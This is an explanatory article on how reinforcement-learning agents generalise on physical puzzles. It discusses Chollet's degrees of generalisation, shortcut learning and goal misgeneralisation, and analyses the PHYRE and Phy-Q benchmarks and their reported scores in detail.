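# Broad and local generalisation in reinforcement-learning agents for physical tasks

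## The difference between learning a rule and succeeding on similar tasks

Generalisation is a trained system's ability to handle situations that differ from those it met in training. In physical tasks, such as rolling a ball to a target or lifting a cup with a robot arm, the difference may be slight, as when the cup stands a few centimetres further left. It may also change how the task is built, as when a slope replaces a level floor. Researchers call success on slight variations local generalisation, and success on tasks built in a different way broad generalisation. An agent (the system that learns and acts) can do well at local generalisation despite having learned very little about how objects behave, so several benchmarks now measure the two separately. Among the earliest were PHYRE, a set of simulated puzzles from 2019, and Phy-Q, a set of levels for the video game Angry Birds from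 2021.

### A round block on a shelf

Suppose a developer trains an agent on a game in which a slingshot on the left launches a bird. A round block rests on a flat shelf, and a target that the bird cannot reach directly sits at the far end of the shelf. The agent gets one shot and passes the level if the bird hits the block and the block rolls into the target. The developer generates a thousand levels from this one template by moving the shelf up, down, nearer and further away. Each level is a task. In all of them, the block happens to sit the same distance in front of the target.

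Training could produce an agent that maps the target's position to a launch angle, which we can call the angle policy. This policy ignores the block, but it works because any angle that fits the target's position also sends the bird into the block. Training could instead produce an agent that finds the round block and aims at it, which we can call the block policy. Both policies will pass nearly all of two hundred new levels from the same template, so we can't tell them apart by their scores.

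Now the developer draws a new template in which a ramp replaces the flat shelf, with the block at the top and the target at the bottom. The angle policy launches the bird at the block's old position relative to the target and misses. The block policy hits the block, which rolls down the ramp into the target.

The block policy follows a physical rule, a strategy stated in terms of objects and forces rather than exact coordinates. In *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence*, Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021) grouped their levels by such rules, including rolling, and designed each level so that aiming at the right object is enough to solve it. They also warn that success on new levels from a familiar template may come from a memorised special-purpose trick. The block policy is not enough if the ramp slopes upwards to the target, because a light tap sends the block rolling back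 and the agent must also judge force. Whether an agent has "the rule" therefore depends on which tasks the rule has to solve.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (here, the arrangement of objects) and chooses an action (the launch). The environment then changes according to its physics and gives the agent a number called the reward. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

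The meaning of "task" varies. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a goal set in an environment, so finding the exit and patrolling the corridors are different tasks in the same maze. In the puzzle benchmarks, a task is one specific level.

If the reward is 1 for passing a one-shot level and 0 for failing, the value of the opening state is the probability of passing. Both policies in the shelf example earn close to 1 on every training level. The reward doesn't favour the block policy, so which of the two emerges depends on which is easier for the network to learn and on what the developer happened to vary.

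### A family of tasks, written formally

The standard model of a single reinforcement-learning problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function (the physics) and a distribution over starting states. To talk about generalisation we need many such problems at once. The contextual Markov decision process supplies them by adding a context c, a description of the particular level. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

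M = (S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′|c), p(c)).

S′ is the set of underlying states, A the set of actions, R the reward function and T the transition function. C is the set of possible contexts, and p(c) is the probability of drawing each one. Given a context, p(s′|c) gives the probability of each starting state, and φ determines which observation in O the agent receives. The context changes only between episodes. In the shelf example, it would list the height and distance of the shelf, the size of the block and the shape of the surface. The agent may not see all of this. For example, a screenshot shows a ramp but not its friction.

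A test of generalisation needs two distributions over contexts, p_train and p_test. In the zero-shot case, the agent gets no further training on the test contexts. Procgen, a suite of arcade games from OpenAI, is a simple example. It generates each level from a number called a seed. In the standard protocol, an agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 seeds and is then tested on the full range of seeds.

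Let S(π, p) be the probability that policy π solves a task whose context comes from p, averaged over contexts:

S(π, p) = E_{c∼p} [ Pr(π solves task c) ].

The generalisation gap is the difference

Gap(π) = S(π, p_train) − S(π, p_test).

Kirk and colleagues define the gap as the expected return on the training levels minus the expected return on the test levels. Expected return equals the pass rate when the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Because this definition uses the training levels themselves, a large gap may only mean that the agent memorised them. To compare local with broad generalisation, it is better to replace the training levels with new levels from the same template. If the angle policy passed 90 per cent of new flat levels and 5 per cent of ramp levels, its gap would be 85 percentage points. A block policy that passed 90 and 80 per cent would have a gap of 10 points.

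The gap is easy to misread on its own. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent that acts at random probably has a gap of zero, because it does equally badly everywhere, and that the test tasks may be easier or harder than the training tasks. They recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score.

### Chollet's spectrum

The terms "local" and "broad" come from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), an essay on how to evaluate AI systems. Chollet distinguished four degrees of generalisation.

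Chollet's scale of generalisation starts with systems that do not generalise at all. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible board is at this level, as is a sorting algorithm with a proof of correctness, because neither faces any uncertainty. Local generalisation, or robustness, is the ability to handle new examples from a known distribution after dense sampling of that distribution. Chollet's example is an image classifier that learns from many labelled pictures of cats and dogs and then sorts pictures it has not seen. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen. A car that drives itself under all conditions would have this ability, as would a household robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation extends to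 entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with what the system has met before. The only examples Chollet could name in 2019 were living things, above all humans.

Another of Chollet's distinctions matters at least as much for reading benchmark scores. A situation may be new to a system but familiar to its developer. Imagine a heuristic agent, which follows hand-written rules and learns nothing, whose developer has told it to shoot at round objects. It passes both flat levels and ramp levels. If we count only the agent's own experience, this looks like impressive generalisation. Chollet's "developer-aware" measure treats the developer as part of the system and counts only success in situations that neither the agent nor the developer had met. The agent's success on ramp levels would therefore count only if the developer had not seen such levels before writing the rule.

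Training data, like hand-written knowledge, can hide a lack of generalisation. Chollet describes a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each and answers a new situation with the action of its nearest stored neighbour. Given unlimited training data, such a table can "solve" any video game. The angle policy is close to such a table, since another million flat levels would make its angles more exact but would not help it on the ramp. The same concern applies to models pretrained on text and images from the web, because Chollet includes outside knowledge from pretraining among the things that let a system score well on tests of this kind. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, may have learned a good deal about rolling objects before it is tested on a benchmark.

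### Interpolation, recombination and extrapolation

Chollet's degrees of generalisation are qualitative. Contexts allow a finer description, based on where the test contexts lie relative to the training contexts. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator that has two settings, friction and gravity. During training, only one setting at a time varies between 0.5 and 1, while the other stays at 1.

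A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation, since it falls within what the agent saw. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.9 is what the survey calls combinatorial interpolation and what one can more simply call recombination: the agent has met each value, but never this pair. A test at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values lie outside the training range. (The survey also describes recombination as testing inside the convex hull of the training contexts, roughly the shape a rubber band would make around them. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.9 is outside that hull, so the description in terms of seen values and unseen pairs is the safer one.)

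A new friction or gravity value can fall between two that the agent has seen, but a new surface shape, such as a ramp, cannot, because shapes, unlike numbers, have no order. Kirk and colleagues rank interpolation along an ordered factor as probably the easiest test, followed by new combinations that involve an unordered factor, extrapolation along an ordered factor, and, hardest of all, extrapolation to an entirely new value of an unordered factor. Difficulty also grows with the number of factors that change at once.

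If the agent trained only on flat shelves, the ramp is a new value of an unordered factor and belongs to the hardest class. If the training levels had also included square blocks sliding down ramps, a round block on a ramp would be a recombination, and a failure there would be more informative because the agent had seen all the parts in training. For tests that involve extrapolation, Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to succeed without prior knowledge, built-in assumptions or some adaptation during the test.

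Such comparisons require researchers to set each factor separately. When a single seed generates the whole level, as in Procgen, researchers can control little beyond the number of training levels, and they can't easily tell whether a test level interpolates between factor values seen in training or recombines them.

### Shortcut learning

The angle policy is an example of a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with the same arrangement very well. When the shapes could appear in any corner,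 its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures from the same source can show which of these rules a network has learned, however many pictures it contains.

The best-known case in reinforcement learning is CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced for measuring performance on unseen levels. The character starts at the left, dodges obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They still avoided the obstacles, so their skills had carried over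 but the goal had not. A low score alone does not distinguish this failure from incompetence, so evaluators also have to look at what the agent did.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. These agents extrapolated successfully, in the previous section's sense of the term. This is probably because running to the wall no longer reliably led to the reward, so the coin became the better thing to follow.

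In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made games easier, so that harder tasks could not explain a drop in score. In the table-tennis game Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, and earlier work had found that agents read the ball's height off that paddle. When the researchers froze the opponent's paddle while the ball was heading towards the agent, returning the ball became no harder, yet scores fell. Across 17 Atari games, every type of agent they tested did worse on the altered versions, while humans in a study of 128 people could keep up their scores on many of them. One type of agent that works with a list of objects instead of raw pixels lost the least, about 20 per cent, and one pixel-based type stayed above human level on average despite its losses.

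Robot policies that learn from human demonstrations also take shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a policy on demonstrations that always paired one camera viewpoint with one instruction and a second viewpoint with another. When given the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) measured how often robots attempted the task that matched the viewpoint, separately from how often they succeeded at the instructed task. This distinguished following the wrong cue from failing to execute the task. Models trained on the same data differed widely, and SmolVLA, one of the smaller models, showed no shortcut behaviour where larger ones did. The training data alone therefore do not determine whether a model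 takes an available shortcut.

### Where the line falls

Whether a test is local or broad depends on the training set as much as on the test. A new ramp level is a broad test for an agent that has seen only flat shelves, but a local one for an agent trained on ramps. Tasks differ by degree, so designers have to choose a cut-off, and they choose differently. Chollet counted unseen CoinRun levels as local generalisation only, because they come from the same generator as the training levels. Xue and colleagues used Chollet's terms but drew the line between templates that share a rule, so an agent passes their broad test by rolling blocks in layouts it has not seen. This requires much less than making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and a good score would not show broad generalisation in Chollet's sense.

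Some benchmark designers do not draw a single line between local and broad generalisation. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents control the heating and cooling of simulated buildings, with separate tests for new goals, new building physics, new sets of controls and new types of building. In one experiment on building physics, agents trained across many houses kept most of 100 unseen houses near the right temperature but failed badly in a few, while agents trained on the particular house they controlled did well in all of them. In another test, agents train on retail stores and then move to warehouses. By the conventions of the puzzle benchmarks, the unseen houses would be a local test and the warehouses a broad one, although both are new to the agent.

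## PHYRE: new puzzles from known and unknown templates

PHYRE (short for "physical reasoning") is a collection of simulated puzzles from Facebook AI Research. It tests local generalisation with new tasks from templates the agent has trained on, and broad generalisation with tasks from templates it has not trained on. Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues published the puzzles in *PHYRE* (2019), along with the scores of five simple agents. Later agents have raised the local generalisation score to about 86 out of 100. The broad generalisation score remains far lower, though how much lower depends on easily overlooked details of the test.

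### The puzzles

Each puzzle is a two-dimensional world seen from the side, containing balls, bars, sticks and jars. Some bodies stay fixed, while others fall, roll and collide under gravity and slight friction. The goal is always to make two particular bodies, such as a green ball and a purple floor, touch for at least three seconds. The agent acts once, before anything moves, by adding a ball whose position and radius it chooses. The simulator then runs, and the agent finds out whether it reached the goal. If it failed, the world resets and the agent can try again, up to 100 times. The agent sees an image of the opening scene in which colour marks each body's role, including which two must touch, so it needs no written instructions.

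An agent can have the right idea for solving a puzzle and still fail because it places the ball slightly wrong. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (Girdhar, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) shows a puzzle in which a green ball sits on a platform. A small added ball fails to knock it off and a larger one succeeds, but a ball placed slightly further left fails.

PHYRE has two tiers. In the one-ball tier, an action sets the ball's two coordinates and its radius. In the two-ball tier, the agent places two balls at once, which takes six numbers and makes a lucky guess much rarer. Each tier has 25 templates with 100 tasks each. The tasks in a template share a goal and a general design but differ in the size, position and angle of the bodies.

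Bakhtin and colleagues made sure that every task has a solution that still works when the ball shifts by half a pixel. They also tried to avoid templates with a "master solution", a single placement that solves nearly all 100 tasks. They concede that tasks from the same template will inevitably share some solutions. An agent could therefore do well on familiar templates by remembering roughly where the ball goes, much as the angle policy did with its flat shelves.

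### Two ways to divide the tasks

In the within-template test, the agent trains on 80 of the 100 tasks in every template and is scored on the other 20. In the cross-template test, it trains on all the tasks in 20 templates and is scored on tasks from the remaining five.

Both divisions produce sets of the same size. *DeepPHY*, a later suite of tests for vision-language models that includes PHYRE, lists them.

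Each division in *DeepPHY* (2025) has 1,600 training tasks, 400 validation tasks (for choosing an agent's settings) and 500 test tasks, so a smaller training set can't explain a lower score on unseen templates.

A single random division could happen to be easy or hard, so PHYRE comes with ten fixed divisions, called folds, for each test. Researchers train and test an agent once on each fold, then report the mean score and the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around the mean.

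### How AUCCESS rewards early solutions

PHYRE's main score, AUCCESS, depends on how many tasks an agent solves and how early it solves them. Let s_k be the percentage of test tasks that the agent has solved by attempt k. AUCCESS is a weighted average of s_1 to s_100:

AUCCESS = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k, with w_k = log(k + 1) − log(k).

The weights shrink quickly. They sum to log(101), because each term cancels part of the next. The first attempt therefore carries log(2)/log(101), or 15 per cent of the total, and the hundredth carries 0.2 per cent.

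Suppose an agent solves every task at exactly attempt m. Then s_k is 0 before attempt m and 100 from there on. The weights from m to 100 add up to log(101) − log(m), so

AUCCESS = 100 × (1 − log(m)/log(101)).

An agent that always succeeds at the first attempt scores 100, and one that always needs two attempts scores 85. An agent that always needs 11 attempts scores 100 × (1 − ln 11/ln 101), or about 48, even though it solves every puzzle.

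An agent that solves 48 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt and never solves the rest would also score 48, so AUCCESS alone can't distinguish slow success from partial failure. Bakhtin and colleagues also report the percentage of tasks solved within ten attempts, to encourage agents that succeed early.

### The baseline agents

The random agent tries placements at random and learns nothing.

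The memorising agent generates 10,000 random placements and counts how many training tasks each one solves. In the test it tries them in order, starting with the most successful, without observing the puzzle. On familiar templates it is told which template a task comes from and keeps a separate ranking for each. On unseen templates it uses a single ranking for all tasks.

The third agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each possible action, which in PHYRE is the probability that a placement will work. Bakhtin and colleagues simulated 100,000 random placements per training task and trained the network to predict from the opening image and the placement whether it would succeed. In the test, the DQN ranks 10,000 placements for each task and tries them in order, without learning from failed attempts.

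The other two agents are versions of the memorising agent and the DQN that keep learning during the test. After each test task, the memorising agent updates its ranking and the DQN updates its network, each using the results of its own attempts.

Bakhtin and colleagues also tried PPO and A2C, two widely used policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. Training was unstable, and neither method produced an agent that beat random guessing. PHYRE's scores for learning agents therefore come mostly from networks trained on many labelled outcomes to evaluate proposed placements. These scores provide little evidence about agents that learn a policy by trial and error.

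### What the baseline agents scored

Bakhtin and colleagues report these AUCCESS scores, with the standard deviation over the ten folds:

| Test | Random | Memorising | Memorising, learning during the test | DQN | DQN, learning during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ball, within templates | 13.7 ± 0.5 | 2.4 ± 0.3 | – | 77.6 ± 1.1 | – |
| One ball, across templates | 13.0 ± 5.0 | 18.5 ± 5.1 | 22.8 ± 5.0 | 36.8 ± 9.7 | 56.2 ± 10.5 |
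| Two balls, within templates | 3.6 ± 0.6 | 3.2 ± 0.2 | – | 67.8 ± 1.5 | – |
| Two balls, across templates | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 2.3 | 4.9 ± 3.1 | 23.2 ± 9.1 | 39.6 ± 11.1 |

The dashes mark cases in which learning during the test brought no benefit, so that the best setting was to switch it off.

With one ball, the DQN's generalisation gap is 40.8 points. The random agent scores about the same in both tests, so the unseen templates are not harder to solve by luck. With two balls, the gap is 44.6 points. The percentages of tasks solved within ten attempts show a similar pattern. With one ball, the DQN solved 81.4 per cent on familiar templates and 34.5 per cent on unseen ones.

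Still, the DQN's 36.8 is well above the random agent's 13.0, so some of what it learned carries over to unseen templates. Part of this may be a simple preference for placements that are useful in many scenes, which is presumably how the memorising agent reaches 18.5 without using the image of the puzzle. The DQN's lead of about 18 points over the memorising agent is better evidence that it gets something from the image that applies beyond the training templates.

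The memorising agent's score of 2.4 on familiar templates is surprisingly low, because the agent starts with the placements that solved the most training tasks from the same template. That should work at least as well as guessing. The score is not a misprint, since the agent scored between 2.0 and 2.9 on all ten folds, and Girdhar and colleagues repeat the figure. A fault in the agent seems likelier than a real weakness of memorising, although Bakhtin and colleagues mention none. The score should have shown how much of the DQN's 77.6 an agent could get by reusing old placements. Given the likely fault, it can't support the claim that memorising fails on familiar templates.

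### Learning during the test

Learning during the test raises the DQN's one-ball score on unseen templates from 36.8 to 56.2, but the score then includes tasks from templates the agent has already trained on. The 500 test tasks come from five templates, 100 from each. By the time the agent reaches the fiftieth task from a template, it has trained on the previous 49, with up to 100 attempts at each.

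The score of 56.2 therefore reflects both broad and local generalisation. The agent has to generalise broadly on the first task or so from each template, but later tasks increasingly resemble the within-template test. Reporting results by task order, instead of averaging over all tasks, would separate the two abilities. Even the agent's first-attempt success on a task benefits from what it learned on earlier tasks, including from attempts made long after it first failed at them.

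This is reasonable to measure. A robot in a new kitchen could also learn from its mistakes, and an agent that picks up a new template after a few examples is more useful than one that doesn't. But 56.2 is not a zero-shot score, so the right comparison for the DQN's 77.6 is 36.8.

### Why the folds differ so much

The DQN's score varies by about 1 point from fold to fold on familiar templates and by about 10 points on unseen ones. Within-template folds vary less because each tests tasks from all 25 templates, and they differ only in which 20 tasks they take from each. A cross-template fold tests only five templates, and templates differ greatly in difficulty. Random guessing solves some tasks within a few attempts and needs thousands for others.

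The random agent shows this most clearly because it does not learn. Its standard deviation is also ten times as large across templates as within them. The random agent scored 3.8 on its worst fold and 22.5 on its best, while the DQN scored 22.8 and 44.4 on the same two folds. Much of the DQN's spread therefore seems to come from the choice of templates.

Comparisons between agents are more reliable when both are tested on the same folds. The DQN that learns during the test beat the ordinary DQN on all ten folds, by between 2.4 and 26.5 points, so the improvement is clear despite the large standard deviations. When two studies use different folds, a difference of ten points may be due only to the choice of folds.

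### Agents that learn from motion

The DQN learns only whether a placement worked. It does not use what happened after the placement, such as a ball bouncing off a bar and just missing the target. Several groups have tried to use this information.

Girdhar and colleagues trained networks to predict how a scene will unfold and then use the prediction to classify whether a placement will solve the puzzle. On familiar templates, ten seconds of prediction raised their best agent's score from 76.7 to 80.0. The benefit was largest in puzzles with many objects. On unseen templates, the agent scored 40.7 without prediction and 40.3 with it. The predicted motion looked realistic on these templates, but Girdhar and colleagues think it was not accurate enough to distinguish a hit from a near miss.

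Qi, Wang and colleagues (2020) did better with a network that follows each object separately. In *Learning Long-term Visual Dynamics with Region Proposal Interaction Networks*, they reached 85.2 on familiar templates and 42.2 on unseen ones. In *Physical Reasoning Using Dynamics-Aware Models*, Ahmed, Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) kept the DQN but added a second training objective that ties each placement to the motion it causes. The agent doesn't have to predict any motion during the test. It scored 86.2 and 41.9 with one ball, and 77.6 and 24.3 with two.

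Ahmed and colleagues give an example that comes close to showing the difference between learning a rule and remembering a position. It uses two puzzles whose slopes lean in opposite directions. On the second puzzle, an ordinary DQN did not settle on one of two sets of placements, while a version of their agent chose correctly. The overall scores are less encouraging. Between 2019 and 2021, the best one-ball score on familiar templates rose by 8.6 points. On unseen templates, the best score without learning during the test rose by 5.4 points, less than the standard deviation across the folds.

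### Is prediction necessary?

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*, asked whether agents need to predict motion. They fine-tuned image classifiers, pretrained on other pictures, to judge from the opening scene, with the ball in place, whether the attempt would succeed. The classifier that did best on unseen templates, a vision transformer, scored 56.3 on them and 84.2 on familiar ones.

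That score is 14 points above the 42.2 of Qi and colleagues, but the comparison, which Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023) make in their survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, is doubtful. Li and colleagues list the network of Qi and colleagues at 50.9 on unseen templates, not 42.2, and the agent of Girdhar and colleagues at 52.6, not 40.3. The figures Li and colleagues give for familiar templates are almost identical to the original ones. One would expect this pattern if the higher scores came from one fold, or a few, with fairly easy templates. Their standard deviation of only about 2 points also suggests this, since it is 7 to 10 points in ten-fold results. In Li and colleagues' own comparison, the vision transformer leads the network of Qi and colleagues by about 5 points.

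Another experiment by Li and colleagues is more informative about the gap. They gave a video classifier real simulator frames, one second apart, from after the ball was placed. With only the opening frame, the classifier scored 73.5 on familiar templates and 46.0 on unseen ones. With four real frames it scored 86.8 and 73.8, and with eight it reached about 95 on both. When they replaced the real frames with a network's predictions, the scores fell to 75.2 and 46.4 at best.

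Eight frames cover seven seconds of real motion, which may often show the outcome, so the classifier may need to do little more than detect that two objects are touching. Even so, the result narrows down where agents fail. They can recognise success in a template they have never seen, but they can't predict well enough which placement will succeed.

*Object-centric Denoising Diffusion Models for Physical Reasoning* (Lange, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts motion by starting from random noise and refining the paths of all objects at once. A user can fix where an object starts and ends, and the model fills in the motion between. Lange and colleagues did not use it to solve PHYRE tasks, so it has no AUCCESS score. After training on all 25 templates, it predicted some far better than others and did worst where many objects interact. Lange and colleagues suspect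 that PHYRE's objects appear in too few relative positions, which lets a model tie a collision to a particular layout instead of learning how collisions work in general. The model generalised beyond its training paths only when they shifted whole scenes by random amounts during training.

### Language models that run experiments

In the most recent work, *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) gave a language model access to the simulator. They turned PHYRE into Interphyre, in which an agent can inspect a scene, run simulations and change objects to see what happens. A "level" in Interphyre corresponds to a template in PHYRE. Their agent writes down what it learns as short pieces of advice and reads them before later puzzles, while the model's weights stay fixed.

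On the two hardest levels, models that had to answer without experiments almost always failed. With experiments and written advice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 83 per cent of new puzzles from one level and 96 per cent from the other, while GPT-6 Astra solved 100 and 76 per cent respectively. These results measure local generalisation, because the advice came from other puzzles of the same level.

Chandra and colleagues also tested broad generalisation. They gave an agent facing the catapult level advice collected only from easier levels, and its success rate rose from 11 to 44 per cent. The agent without advice could also run experiments, so the improvement comes from the advice. This is some of the clearest evidence on PHYRE-style puzzles that lessons from one design can help with another.

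The advice is only partly general. In one piece of advice, written after practising on the catapult level, the agent identifies drop height as the main control on how far the object flies, which is close to a physical rule. It then recommends starting at a height of −0.5, a coordinate that would be useless in a differently built scene.

None of these percentages are comparable with AUCCESS. Bakhtin and colleagues discouraged agents that search for a solution in the simulator before making an attempt, because this goes against the spirit of PHYRE, whereas Interphyre tests the ability to experiment.

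### Rules absent from training

PHYRE's cross-template score may be a poor test of whether an agent learned physical rules. Each template has its own design, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that the tasks within a template share a high-level strategy, so holding out five templates may mean holding out five strategies. An agent could learn general rules for tipping over jars and rolling balls down slopes, but still fail if the test templates require it to prop up a falling bar. Its score would then look the same as that of an agent that had memorised positions.

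One reply is that gravity, friction and collisions work the same way in all 25 templates, so an agent that understood them could work out a new strategy for itself. The results with real frames support this up to a point. An agent that could predict motion accurately would only have to search through placements until it found one that works, and would not need a strategy from training. On this view, a low cross-template score does show that the agent has not learned the dynamics well enough to use them in a new scene.

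But that is a much harder test than applying a known rule in a new layout. A person can know that round things roll down slopes without being able to work out where a ball will land after three bounces. PHYRE's cross-template score combines both demands, so a low score could come from failing either one. Separating them requires test templates whose rules the agent has already encountered in training, as in Phy-Q's broad test.

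## Phy-Q: different layouts that share one physical rule

Phy-Q is a set of puzzles in a research version of the video game Angry Birds. Xue and colleagues at the Australian National University posted it in 2021 and later published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They grouped the levels by the physical rule that solves them. An agent trains on some layouts that require a rule and is tested on other layouts that require the same one, whereas PHYRE's cross-template test doesn't guarantee that the training and test puzzles share a rule. However, two layouts share a rule only if the rule is worded broadly enough, and in a few groups the training levels suggest a different rule from the one the test requires.

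### The game and its 15 scenarios

The agent launches birds from a slingshot and passes a level if it destroys every pig with the birds provided. Blocks of wood, ice or stone can move and break, while platforms stay fixed. Objects lose health points in collisions and disappear when they have none left. Larger pigs start with more health points. The agent can request a screenshot or a list of the visible objects with their outlines and colours, but it isn't told their mass or friction. Melnik and colleagues call Phy-Q a comparatively simple testbed for reinforcement learning because each level allows only a few shots.

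Xue and colleagues designed 75 templates by hand and divided them into 15 scenarios, each with its own rule:

| Scenario | Rule | Training templates | Test templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single force | Hit the target once | 3 | 2 |
| Multiple forces | Hit the target several times | 3 | 2 |
| Rolling | Roll a round object along a surface to the target | 3 | 3 |
| Falling | Make an object fall onto the target | 3 | 2 |
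| Sliding | Slide an object that isn't round along a surface to the target | 3 | 2 |
| Bouncing | Bounce an object off a surface to the target | 3 | 3 |
| Relative weight | Move the object with the correct weight | 3 | 2 |
| Relative height | Move the object with the correct height | 2 | 2 |
| Relative width | Choose the object or opening with the correct width | 2 | 2 |
| Shape difference | Move or destroy the object with the correct shape | 2 | 2 |
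| Non-greedy actions | Reach fewer targets now to reach more later | 3 | 2 |
| Structural analysis | Hit the point that makes a structure collapse | 3 | 3 |
| Clearing paths | Open a path before going for the target | 3 | 2 |
| Adequate timing | Act within a time limit | 1 | 1 |
| Manoeuvring | Guide a bird by using its special power in flight | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 41 | 34 |

The scenarios on rolling, falling, sliding and bouncing come from research on what infants understand about motion. Those on weight, height, width, shape and stability reflect abilities that infants usually acquire later. The remaining scenarios, apart from the two about direct hits, come mostly from problems that robots face in homes and workplaces.

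Phy-Q's idea of testing one rule at a time goes back to *Hi-Phy* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021), released earlier the same year. *Hi-Phy* arranged 15 "capabilities" in three levels of difficulty, from direct hits through simple motion to complex tasks, and tested agents on new templates for the same capability. It set aside scores on familiar templates because a high score might only mean that the template was easy to solve by exploration. Phy-Q drops the three levels, adds ten templates and reports scores on both new and familiar templates.

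### From one template to a hundred tasks

A program generates 100 tasks from each template, or 7,500 in all. It moves the objects within a suitable range and adds distracting objects at random positions.

Moving objects can destroy the puzzle. In one rolling template, a round block has to roll down a ramp to a pig that the bird can't reach directly. If the program moved the pig into the open, the agent could shoot it directly. The designers therefore worked out constraints for each template and wrote them into the program, such as which objects the bird must or must not be able to reach and where objects may stand. Anyone who adds a template to the code that Xue, Pinto and colleagues released has to add its constraints too.

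The distractions make some shortcuts less useful. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Based Task Generation through Causal Sequence of Physical Interactions*, give the example of an agent that always shoots at whichever block has a clear path to it. With extra blocks in the scene, this agent will often shoot at the wrong one.

Phy-Q's design ensures that the rule solves every task, but other solutions may also work. Gamage and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Phy-Q, measured this problem in a new set of Angry Birds levels by having an agent shoot at every movable block except the correct one. In levels whose solution takes four physical interactions, such as rolling a block into a pig, 8 per cent of these shots succeeded. The intended shot solved only 91 per cent of these levels unless the generator tested it first and discarded the levels where it failed. Phy-Q's levels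 come from a different generator, so its rates may differ, but passing a single Phy-Q level still does not prove that the agent used the rule.

### The two splits

A template t is a set of 100 tasks, and a scenario s is the union of its templates. No task belongs to two templates.

For local generalisation, the agent trains on a subset A of one template and is tested on the rest:

A ⊂ t, with |A| = 80 and |t \ A| = 20.

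For broad generalisation, let T(s) be the set of templates in scenario s. Xue and colleagues divide it into a training set U(s) and a test set V(s):

U(s) ∪ V(s) = T(s), with U(s) ∩ V(s) = ∅.

The agent trains on the tasks of every template in U(s) and is tested on the tasks of every template in V(s). One rule solves every task in s, so the rule needed for the test tasks also solves every training task. Xue and colleagues introduced this condition to avoid the ambiguity of PHYRE's cross-template scores.

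A new agent is trained for each scenario. An agent trained on rolling is tested only on rolling. It never has to work out which of the 15 rules a level requires, which makes the test easier than it may sound.

The local and broad tests also differ in the amount of training data, unlike in PHYRE. An agent trains on 80 tasks from one template in the local test and on 100 to 400 tasks from one to four templates in the broad test. Phy-Q also has only one published division of templates into training and test sets, while PHYRE has ten. The six rolling templates could be split in half in 20 ways, and some of these are probably harder than others, so one division isn't enough to measure how much the score depends on the choice.

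### Rolling, template by template

In all six rolling templates, something round has to roll along a surface into a pig. The templates differ in what rolls, on what surface, and what keeps the bird from hitting the pig directly:

| Template | What rolls | Surface | Pig | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Bird | Ramp | Not directly reachable | Training |
| 3.2 | Round block | Flat | Path blocked | Training |
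| 3.3 | Round block | Ramp | Path blocked | Training |
| 3.4 | Bird | Flat | Not directly reachable | Test |
| 3.5 | Round block | Not specified | Not directly reachable | Test |
| 3.6 | Round block | Ramp | Not directly reachable | Test |

Judging by these descriptions, the test templates only recombine parts that appeared in training, which is usually easier for an agent than handling a new part. Template 3.6 is especially close to 3.3, since only the pig's protection differs. An agent that has learned to hit the round block at the top of a ramp could do the same here.

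Template 3.4 is more demanding because the agent has seen a bird roll down a ramp and a block roll along a flat surface, but never a bird roll along a flat surface. Suppose it has learned to find the round block and hit it. That strategy solves 3.2 and 3.3 in training and could solve 3.5 and 3.6 in the test, but in 3.4 the bird itself has to roll. The agent would pass about two thirds of the test tasks, and its average score would not show that it had fully learned to roll the block but had not learned to roll the bird.

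### Bouncing, template by template

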